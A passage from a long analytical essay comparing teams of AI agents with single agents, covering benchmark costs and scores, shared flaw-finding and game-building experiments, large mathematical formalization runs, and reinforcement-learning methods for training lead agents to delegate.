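| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
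| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four differences in score, only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, but the p-value is still only 0.02 after multiplying it by four to correct for this, so the gain is probably real.

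However, the width of the interval implies that the difference between the team and the single agent varied by about 18 points from one application to the next, so the team probably did worse on many of them.

The other three results are weaker evidence against teams than they may seem. At maximum effort, the Opus team could have been anywhere from slightly worse than the single agent to 8 points better. The scores were also close to their ceiling. The Opus team cut the single agent's failure rate by a third, from 10.2% to 6.8%. GPT-6 Sol's medium-effort team also cut failures by a third, from 22.4% to 15.1%, but that 7.3-point drop is easier to detect than the Opus team's 3.4-point drop. A harder benchmark might have shown a clear difference between the Opus team and the single agent.

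The significant gain also seems to conflict with the threshold Kim and colleagues proposed, which holds that adding agents seldom helps once a single agent scores above 45%. GPT-6 Sol's single agent scored 77.6%. The two figures measure different things, since an application can pass most of its tests and still be unfit for use. But the result is a reason not to apply the threshold to partial scores on larger projects.

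### A team or more reasoning effort

A user who wants better results than GPT-6 Sol gives at medium effort could switch to a team or to maximum effort. The team scored 84.9% at $3.07 per application. The single agent at maximum effort scored 89% at $4.82, which is 4.1 points higher for 1.6 times the cost. Chance could account for much of this gap, because Vals AI's comparisons of teams with single agents have margins of error of about 3 to 5 points either way.

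Because the two options cost different amounts, comparing their scores doesn't show which is the better use of money. One way to put them on the same footing is to assume that the single agent's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of cost, as o1's accuracy roughly did with thinking time. Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 11.4 points and multiplied the cost by 3.95. That makes the slope

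11.4 / log₁₀(3.95) = 19.1 points per tenfold increase in cost

A single agent that cost $3.07 would then score

77.6 + 19.1 · log₁₀(3.07/1.22) = 85.3%

The team scored 84.9%. On this estimate, spending money on a team raised the score about as much as spending it on longer thinking. The estimate relies on two effort settings and an assumed curve between them, so testing the single agent at an intermediate effort would give better evidence.

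The team was faster, finishing in 11.9 minutes while the maximum-effort agent took 38.4. If time also follows a smooth curve between the two settings, a single agent that cost as much as the team would take about 26 minutes. A user with a deadline could reasonably choose the team even though it scored no better than a single agent would at the same cost.

A team would be most useful when the single agent is already at maximum effort, provided that spending more still improved the results. For GPT-6 Sol, adding a team at this point raised the cost by 77% and the score by 1.4 points, which is about 6 points per tenfold increase in cost. That is less than a third of the earlier slope, and the true gain could be zero.

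The Opus experiments went up to much higher costs. One agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08. At maximum effort, it cost nearly six times as much and scored slightly lower. A team at maximum effort cost $122, 30 times as much as the medium-effort agent, and scored 1.7 points higher. On this benchmark, neither longer thinking nor delegation was worth the extra money with the stronger model.

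None of the eight set-ups used repeated sampling, which would have been a useful comparison. For the price of one maximum-effort Opus team, five single agents at the same effort could each have built the application, with about $3 left over. The user would still have needed a way to pick the best of the five applications. An agent that clicked through each one, as the benchmark's graders do, might have been able to choose, but it would have added to the cost.

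Choosing a better model was more effective than either. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% in 20 minutes for $4.08, while GPT-6 Sol's best team scored 90.4% in 28 minutes for $8.54. The scores are too close to rank, but the Opus agent cost less than half as much. Anthropic similarly found in 2025 that switching to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's budget.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that some customers would prefer a cheaper, slightly worse result. It expected teams to spread first where the work is valuable enough to justify the cost, with programming as its leading example. On the figures above, each extra point cost about 25 cents with GPT-6 Sol's medium-effort team and about $29 with the maximum-effort Opus team, if the Opus gain was real. A company might pay $98 more per application for fewer faults, since a programmer's time costs far more, but it would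 first want to know that the faults had decreased.

### Why the teams cost more

Most of the extra cost came from agents rereading their contexts at every call. Each sub-agent's context contained the specification and its own work so far. Providers keep a processed copy of recently read text, called a cache, and charge less when the model reads that text again.

At maximum effort, the Opus sub-agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, and the lead read another 17 million. The single agent read 55 million, so the team read more than four times as much.

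The earlier calculation, in which dividing the work reduced the amount of reading, assumed that the total number of calls stayed the same. The amount of text read is roughly the number of calls multiplied by the average context length. If every call includes a 10,000-token specification, agents read 5 million tokens of specification over 500 calls, whether one agent makes them all or five agents make 100 each. A team whose agents have shorter contexts reads more than a single agent only if it makes many more calls.

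The Opus team probably made many more calls because of how its lead organised the work. According to Vals AI, the lead usually began by writing a contract for how the parts of the application would fit together. It then sent out sub-agents in waves, some to build and others to test, and each wave had to wait for the one before. At maximum effort, the team took 2.3 times as long as the single agent. One team ran out of time while still checking its work, at an estimated cost of $189, but this case hardly affects the average.

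GPT-6 Sol's lead divided the application among parallel sub-agents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Its teams were slightly faster than its single agents at medium effort and faster by more than a quarter at maximum effort. The two leads had received the same instruction, so the differences in cost and time came partly from how each model delegates, not only from using a team. How they delegate may change with training.

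The instruction to delegate may have added to the cost, because a lead that follows it will delegate even when it could build the whole application more cheaply alone. A lead free to decide might have used a team only for the applications that benefited.

### Searching for flaws together or separately

Finding flaws in software is easier to divide than building a web application, because the search in one file seldom depends on the search in another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two ways to divide the work. The standard method assigns each agent a section of code to search by itself. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual computer, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and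 new.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the communicating team found 266 using 27 million. That is about 310,000 tokens per flaw for the independent agents and 100,000 for the team, so at first sight communication made the search about three times as efficient.

However, the team could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those directories. Counting only flaws inside them, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

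The team may still have been somewhat more efficient. If about 133 of the flaws it found were in the core code, and we count all 27 million tokens towards them, each took about 200,000 tokens to find. That is a third fewer than the independent agents used per flaw, and the team used some of those tokens to search other code. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, and by chance they could easily have found 15 or 28, which would mean between about 230,000 and 430,000 tokens per flaw.

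The chart also measures tokens "sampled", which normally means tokens that a model writes. That measure leaves out the cost of reading the forum and other agents' reports. Since rereading accounted for most of the extra cost in the web application tests, a comparison in dollars might be less favourable to the team.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That is clearly true of the team's results, since the independent agents missed 254 of the 266 flaws it found. But the team also found 12 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, so adding the independent search would bring only nine more flaws for 6.5 million tokens, or about 720,000 tokens each.

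The freedom to choose where to look was still useful for finding flaws anywhere in the projects. Agents in the team built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation and coordination to overtake uncoordinated search. Its experiment doesn't yet establish that, because the team had more freedom to search than the independent agents as well as the ability to communicate. Testing independent agents that could also search anywhere would separate the two effects.

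The team found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout its run, finding about as many with its tenth million tokens as with its first. Longer thinking, by contrast, produces logarithmic curves, where each further ten points requires multiplying the computation. A steady rate is natural when there is a long list of separate targets, and it should last until the easier flaws run out. The result shows that using more tokens can remain productive when a task has many parts, but it doesn't show that a team can solve one problem too hard for a single agent.

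*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on single problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, *k* communicating agents matched 4*k* independent ones. The paper also reports that independent agents may do better when computation is limited.

### Work in which agents depend on one another

In the search for flaws, one agent's mistake did little harm to the others. Anthropic also tried a task with many dependencies, in which teams had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that ran in a web browser. The teams ranged from 10 to 80 agents and used five Claude models. As before, each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a forum, and the team shared a code repository.

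Anthropic tried three prompts for organising the agents. In the first, it told them only to form teams and work together. In the second, it specified the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. All three produced bad games that ran at speeds unsuited to people and had interfaces that were hard to understand.

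The records of how the agents worked are more informative than the games. Agents submitted changes to the shared code as pull requests, which an agent could then merge into the main version. In teams of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the teams grew from 10 agents to 80.

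Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, largely because each agent typically wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, had both a high merge rate and a substantial amount of shared work.

That progress across models suggests that better models can reduce the overhead of coordination, but neither measure shows whether the work was good. A team can merge every change and still produce a bad game, as these teams did. The smallest team had 10 agents, so the experiment also did not test whether one agent would have made a better game for less money. Anthropic attributes the poor quality partly to the models' lack of taste in games, which adding more agents of the same kind is unlikely to fix.

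The web applications also had interdependent parts, yet teams built them successfully. Those projects were much smaller, and each came with a specification and a lead that combined the parts. A written contract like the Opus lead's can also handle dependencies, by settling how the parts connect before anyone builds them. An open-ended game has no such specification, and its agents would have had to revise any contract as the design changed.

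### Organising a team to solve hard mathematics

A mathematical proof is harder to divide than a web application, but a team can still explore several approaches and check the results. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used research on human organisations to design such a team. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level problems, the hardest in the ArXivMath collection. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four 57%, and a phased organisation 78%.

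Lattimer and colleagues start from the observation that agents working together tend to settle too early on the same idea. They call a line of reasoning that a group fails to escape an "idea basin". In their phased system, agents explore alternatives, and then a team checks each promising answer. They aim to keep the variety of independent attempts while gaining the benefit of joint checking.

The three percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems solved, and each is uncertain because there were so few problems. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, and assume that each arrangement tried each problem once.

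| Arrangement | Problems solved, of 23 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% | 19% to 55% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% | 37% to 74% |
| Phased organisation | 18 | 78% | 58% to 90% |

All three arrangements tried the same problems, so a more sensitive test compares two arrangements only on the problems that one solved and the other didn't. The team of four solved five more problems than the independent agents. The evidence for the team would be strongest if it solved five problems that the independent agents missed, and they solved none that it missed. If the two arrangements were equally good, the probability that all five problems would favour the same one is 2 · (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. So even in the best case, the gain from the team of four is not significant at the usual 5% level. The same is true of the further gain from the phased organisation.

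The whole difference, from 8 solved problems to 18, is much less likely to be due to chance, with a p-value between 0.2% and 4% depending on how much the two sets of solved problems overlap. The phased organisation was therefore probably better than the independent agents on problems of this kind, but the sample is too small to show how much better it was or how much each change contributed.

The headline figures don't show whether the phased system used computation better, because they are success rates without token counts or prices. Exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer both take extra model calls, so the phased system may have spent considerably more than the independent agents. Until we know how much it spent, the rise from 35% to 78% is best treated as the combined effect of organisation and spending, like Anthropic's 90.2%. A fair comparison would give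 the independent agents the same total budget and let a checker choose among their answers.

Some evidence suggests that organising agents into a team can improve results by more than the extra computation alone would. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports that teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 58.7% with the same amount of computation. The gains were largest on benchmarks where a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, an ability that Lattimer and colleagues' checking phase also depends on.

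Lattimer and colleagues also ran a second test, ProgramLab, in which the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and it scored up to 13 points higher than the other. Using the same ten agents removes differences in the number of agents and the model, though one group may still use more tokens than several small teams. A user who adds agents without knowing which structure suits the task could therefore pay for all ten and lose much of the benefit.

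## Very large teams: reports from mathematics and software

Most of the teams described so far had fewer than a hundred agents, but in 2026 AI companies reported runs with up to 10,000. These reports are the main evidence on what happens when a team uses hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as one agent normally would. They are accounts of successes, not controlled experiments, and most come from the companies that did the runs.

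### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in Lean, including every step a human reader would take for granted. Mathematicians expected this to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant for the work.

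In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a formalization in 11 days. Anthropic published it the following month and reports that the agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about 6 billion output tokens. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main Lean mathematics library.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform where anyone with an agent can contribute proofs to a shared project (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Prove2Me stores a project as a graph that links every theorem to the smaller theorems its proof relies on. Any agent could split a theorem into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which unproved theorems were ready to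 work on.

The graph served as a memory outside any agent's context window. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because an agent can use a theorem knowing only its exact statement, even before anyone has proved it.

A false statement can still waste a lot of work. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. They also checked one another's plans. One agent expected a lemma to take a few days, until another noticed that its proof depended on a theorem already estimated to take months.

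People wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University built Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two older formalization projects. Buzzard thinks we learn a great deal from the result about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

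*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that a team of 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens. One agent led the other 999. Each had its own virtual machine and its own branch of a shared code repository, and they all used one database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. No researcher steered them, though the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

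"Dozens" could mean anything from about 24 to 99 agents, so the table assumes 50 for the first run.

| | 11-day run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Output tokens per agent | 120 million | 2 million |
| Output tokens per hour, whole team | 23 million | 70 million |
| Output tokens per hour, each agent | 450,000 | 70,000 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |

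The team of 1,000 agents finished in about a ninth of the time the earlier team took, because it wrote a third as many tokens and wrote them three times as fast. But it was about 20 times as large, so the average agent wrote at less than a sixth of the earlier rate. Helpers may have been waiting for the lead, for each other's theorems or for Lean to check their files.

The proof was one-seventh as long as the original, so the team used more than twice as many tokens per finished line. It saved tokens by finding a shorter proof, and the size of the team is only one possible reason for that. The agents ran on a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, in a different harness. Anthropic also gave them the definitions they needed, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and a list of 59 intermediate results to aim for. That list roughly divided the task in advance, while the earlier team had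 to work out the division as it went along. With so many changes at once, these two runs can't show what the extra 950 or so agents contributed.

Hardware also limited the number of agents. A single machine shared by all the agents reached its limits at about 100, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

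### Ten thousand agents on an unsolved problem

Unlike the Fermat agents, which could follow Wiles's proof, OpenAI's agents had no finished proof to follow when they started on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million Millennium Prize to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

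In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company organised the work.

On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups to try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to look for a breakdown. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

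The researchers took the Euler result as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the groups. The group that found the proof had received such prompts.

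People therefore did the work that a lead agent does in a smaller team, deciding how to allocate tokens and carrying ideas from one group to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the mathematicians' direction. Because people directed the run, it is weak evidence that a lead agent could manage 10,000 others. The second Fermat run is better evidence because an agent led it, although that agent managed only 999 helpers and had milestones to work towards.

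Mathematicians disagree about where the idea for the proof came from. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had made progress on the Euler equations. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently by entirely different means, though the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much credit delegation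 deserves, since choosing a promising approach may be the hardest part of such a problem.

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages in solving Navier–Stokes. That averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents mostly worked without talking to one another. The true averages per agent are probably lower, because the totals seem to include other groups that worked on the same problem.

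OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the output tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, those for the 11-day Fermat run $300,000, and those for the 1,000-agent run $100,000.

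These figures are rough. They leave out everything the agents read, and running a model may cost OpenAI much less than it charges customers. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, called the work a "very expensive process" but expected the costs of running such systems to fall.

### A compiler and a 15,000-page proof

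Agents that write software can't always rely on exact statements to keep their work separate. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks in early 2026 on a single compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler they wrote has 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three kinds of processor.

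The team had no lead, and the agents had no way to send each other messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository. If another agent had already claimed it, the version-control software forced the second agent to choose a different task. After each task, the harness started a new session with an empty context window, so the agents left progress notes for whichever agent came next. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. They read about 14 times as much as they wrote, so an estimate based on output alone would leave out most of the tokens they used.

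Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents started compiling Linux, which is one large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the team progressed no faster than a single agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. A person had divided a task that the agents had been unable to divide themselves. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into tests and other feedback of this kind.

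One agent could have run the same 2,000 sessions in sequence, taking up to 32 weeks but with no conflicting changes to merge. The agents shared little besides code and notes, which a single agent could also have left for itself, so the team's main advantage was probably speed.

More agents would probably not have made a much better compiler either, because the model's own ability seems to have set the limit. By the end, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but did not fully succeed. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

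The largest finished product came from a fairly small team. In October 2026, Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, compared with 1.2 million in the 11-day Fermat run.

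Axiom's agents had much more human help than the Fermat agents. Engineers and mathematicians directed them throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics, and includes the blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start. The work went beyond translation, because the formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places. For one theorem, the team had to take a different route because the published argument had a problem.

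### Results with less reported delegation

Some notable results took far less computation than these runs. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. The model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents. They raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

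Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) breaks down what the sub-agents did. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 contributed ideas to them. Thirty tried to develop new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, which would cost about $1,550 at the price Willison used. The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,200 times as many tokens.

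OpenAI had similar success that summer. An early version of Astra solved ten problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

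OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

A single prompt can lead to many agents. Sumner's instructions were also brief, and the model started 60 sub-agents. It is unclear from the published results how much OpenAI's system delegated while working on the 4,000 problems. If it used one agent for each problem, a good deal of research mathematics needs no team. If it started sub-agents by itself, the manuscripts would be some of the broadest evidence that delegation works without human organisers.

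The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, is just as hard to classify. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes working with Claude as if with one colleague. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the work also drew on at least one public result from a competitor.

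Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. A rough estimate is possible from the length of the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 11-day Fermat run used about 460 output tokens per line and the 1,000-agent run about 1,080. At those rates, the Riemann proof would have taken between 8 and 18 billion output tokens.

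Writing even 8 billion tokens in the 45 days between OpenAI's announcement and the release would require about 2,000 tokens a second, as much as 16 agents in the 11-day Fermat run. Many copies of Claude therefore probably worked on the formalization at once, though finding the argument may have taken far fewer. The proof is a poor example of what a single agent can do, but it isn't evidence that a lead agent divided the work either.

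### What the reports leave open

At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would take almost two years to write 6 billion tokens and 41 years to write 130 billion. Teams of agents did it in days, and their output fitted together into a single valid result. This was far from certain beforehand, as early Fermat teams lost track of their project, and Anthropic's teams of up to 80 agents abandoned much of their work on a fantasy game. The reports show that people can now organise agents to use very large numbers of tokens and produce a result.

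These reports provide little evidence on how results improve with spending, because each run is a single data point and nearly every run was on a different task. The exception is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has two runs, and the larger team used fewer tokens.

Spending the same tokens on independent attempts is a weak alternative for a formalization, because every agent would have to write the whole proof. But a single agent with those tokens might have succeeded by working through the graph of theorems for two years, with no need to coordinate. For Fermat, speed is therefore the only benefit of the team that we can be fairly sure of.

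The natural comparison for the Navier–Stokes result is a run in which the groups don't share ideas. Ten thousand separate attempts of 13 million tokens each would also have had a serious chance of finding the proof, particularly if their errors were largely independent, as the formulas for parallel search require. The successful group had received ideas from the others, but it might have succeeded without them. Repeating the run without sharing would cost about another $6.5 million.

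A smaller experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could rerun the second Fermat set-up with the same model, lemmas and milestones, changing only the number of agents. Each run would cost about $100,000 in output if token use stayed the same. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. OpenAI's proof had been public for more than two months by then, so the later result doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed 10,000 agents.

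Failures are harder to count than successes because companies have less reason to write about them. OpenAI's agents used 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The Euler group used some of these tokens successfully, but OpenAI announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems it tried. If we add the cost of all these tokens to that of Navier–Stokes, the one prize problem the agents solved, the total rises from $6.5 million to $15 million. This may make the method look worse than it is, because the researchers moved agents off the other problems early.

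All four of the large projects also had an automatic way to check the result. With Lean, a thousand agents can combine their work without trusting one another. OpenAI's October release, in which about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, shows the value of this checking. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, but for a famous theorem people can compare the statement with a version that experts have already examined.

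Software tests cover less. Carlini's compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but the programs it produces with every optimisation on run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation off. Carlini had assigned an agent to this problem. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

The Navier–Stokes search is the most encouraging of these cases for work without such checks, because the agents found their proof before Lean verification began. During the 88-hour search, the agents and researchers had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether an argument is valid, and the 17 hours of verification that followed would have exposed any error in the proof. A team that drafts a business strategy or designs a game has no comparable way to check its finished work.

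## Training models to delegate

Longer thinking became worthwhile once developers had trained models to reason. If delegation follows the same pattern, tests on teams of models that haven't been trained to delegate understate how much it can help.

Ho and Denain of Epoch AI made a similar argument in August 2025. Users of GPT-4 used to add phrases such as "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until better training made them unnecessary. Ho and Denain expected prompts that fix the roles of sub-agents to become unnecessary too, because AI companies would spend part of their growing computing budgets on training models to work together. Engineers also can't write rules for every task in advance. An agent partway through a task has more information about it than the engineer who wrote the prompt, so it is better placed to decide how many sub-agents to start and what each should do.

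They wrote that they would not be surprised if major announcements of models trained to coordinate came within a year or two, and they expected rigid frameworks to fade. Five months later, on 27 January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made one such announcement when it released Kimi K2.5 with a "self-directed agent swarm paradigm". Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, took this to include training to break tasks down for several agents to work on at once.

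Rigid frameworks have only partly faded. Lead agents divided up the web applications in Vals AI's tests and ran the 1,000-agent Fermat team. But people directed the Navier–Stokes run and designed the phases that Lattimer and colleagues' mathematics agents followed. The two years end in August 2027.

### How a lead learns to divide work

The training resembles the method that produced R1-Zero, with an added tool that starts sub-agents. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, used it to teach Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to fill in large tables of facts. One training attempt goes as follows:

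1. The lead reads the request and splits it into as many as ten subtasks.
2. It writes a prompt for each subtask. The prompt is the sub-agent's main source of instructions.
3. The lead waits while the sub-agents search and read in parallel, each for up to 20 turns in its own context window.
4. It reads their reports and either starts another round, up to a limit of ten, or merges the findings into a final table.
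5. Software compares the table with a known answer and gives the whole team one reward.

The update then works as it did for R1-Zero, except that it applies to a team's whole attempt instead of a single answer. The model splits the task, assigns the parts and merges the results by writing text, so training can change these steps just as it changes a chain of thought.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, show why a single reward is enough in principle. Their lead starts copies of itself, so all the agents share one set of parameters. The probability of everything the team writes is the product of the probabilities of what each agent writes, given what that agent has read. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

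log *p*(team) = log *p*(lead) + log *p*(sub-agent 1) + log *p*(sub-agent 2) + …

Reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction that raises log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the text produced, in proportion to the reward. For a team, log *p* is the sum of the log probabilities of each agent's text, so the team's update is the sum of the agents' updates. A developer can therefore train on each agent's text separately, using the team's reward, and on average the combined updates are correct for the whole team.

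### Credit for one agent among many

In any single attempt, however, the shared reward can be a very poor measure of an individual agent's work. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four teams attempting to calculate (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) × *e* × *f*. Two teams get it right and two get it wrong, so, ignoring penalties for length, each agent has an advantage of +1 in a successful team and −1 in a failed one. In one failed team, a sub-agent multiplied *e* by *f* correctly while another made a mistake, and the update discouraged both answers.

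Larger teams make this worse. Suppose a team succeeds only if all five of its sub-agents give correct reports, and each is right 90% of the time. The team fails 41% of the time, and 76% of the reports in those failures are correct. With 50 sub-agents that are each right 99% of the time, the team fails about as often, but 97% of the reports in its failures are correct. Good reports still appear more often in successful attempts, so the errors eventually cancel out, but this takes more attempts with a larger team.

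Moonshot avoided the problem by training only the lead. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by the company's Kimi Team, the sub-agents are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training, and the lead treats their reports much like search results. The drawback is that the sub-agents don't get better at their own work. When Xu and colleagues used their trained model only as the lead or only as the sub-agents, the share of correct table entries rose by similar amounts, and it rose further when they used the model in both roles.

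Li and colleagues trained the sub-agents too, except those that failed to return a readable answer. Without this filter, five of eight training runs left the model worse than before, and the other three were unstable. They also tried crediting only the sub-agents whose answers appeared in the lead's final reasoning. This reached 40% accuracy at best, compared with 86% for the filter, because the lead sometimes arrived at the same number on its own.

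In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a second model to judge each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports in failed attempts are not penalized, and harmful reports in successful attempts get no credit. They compared this method with simpler ones on BrowseComp, starting each time from a model already trained on example runs. The last column counts the lead's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group.

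| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
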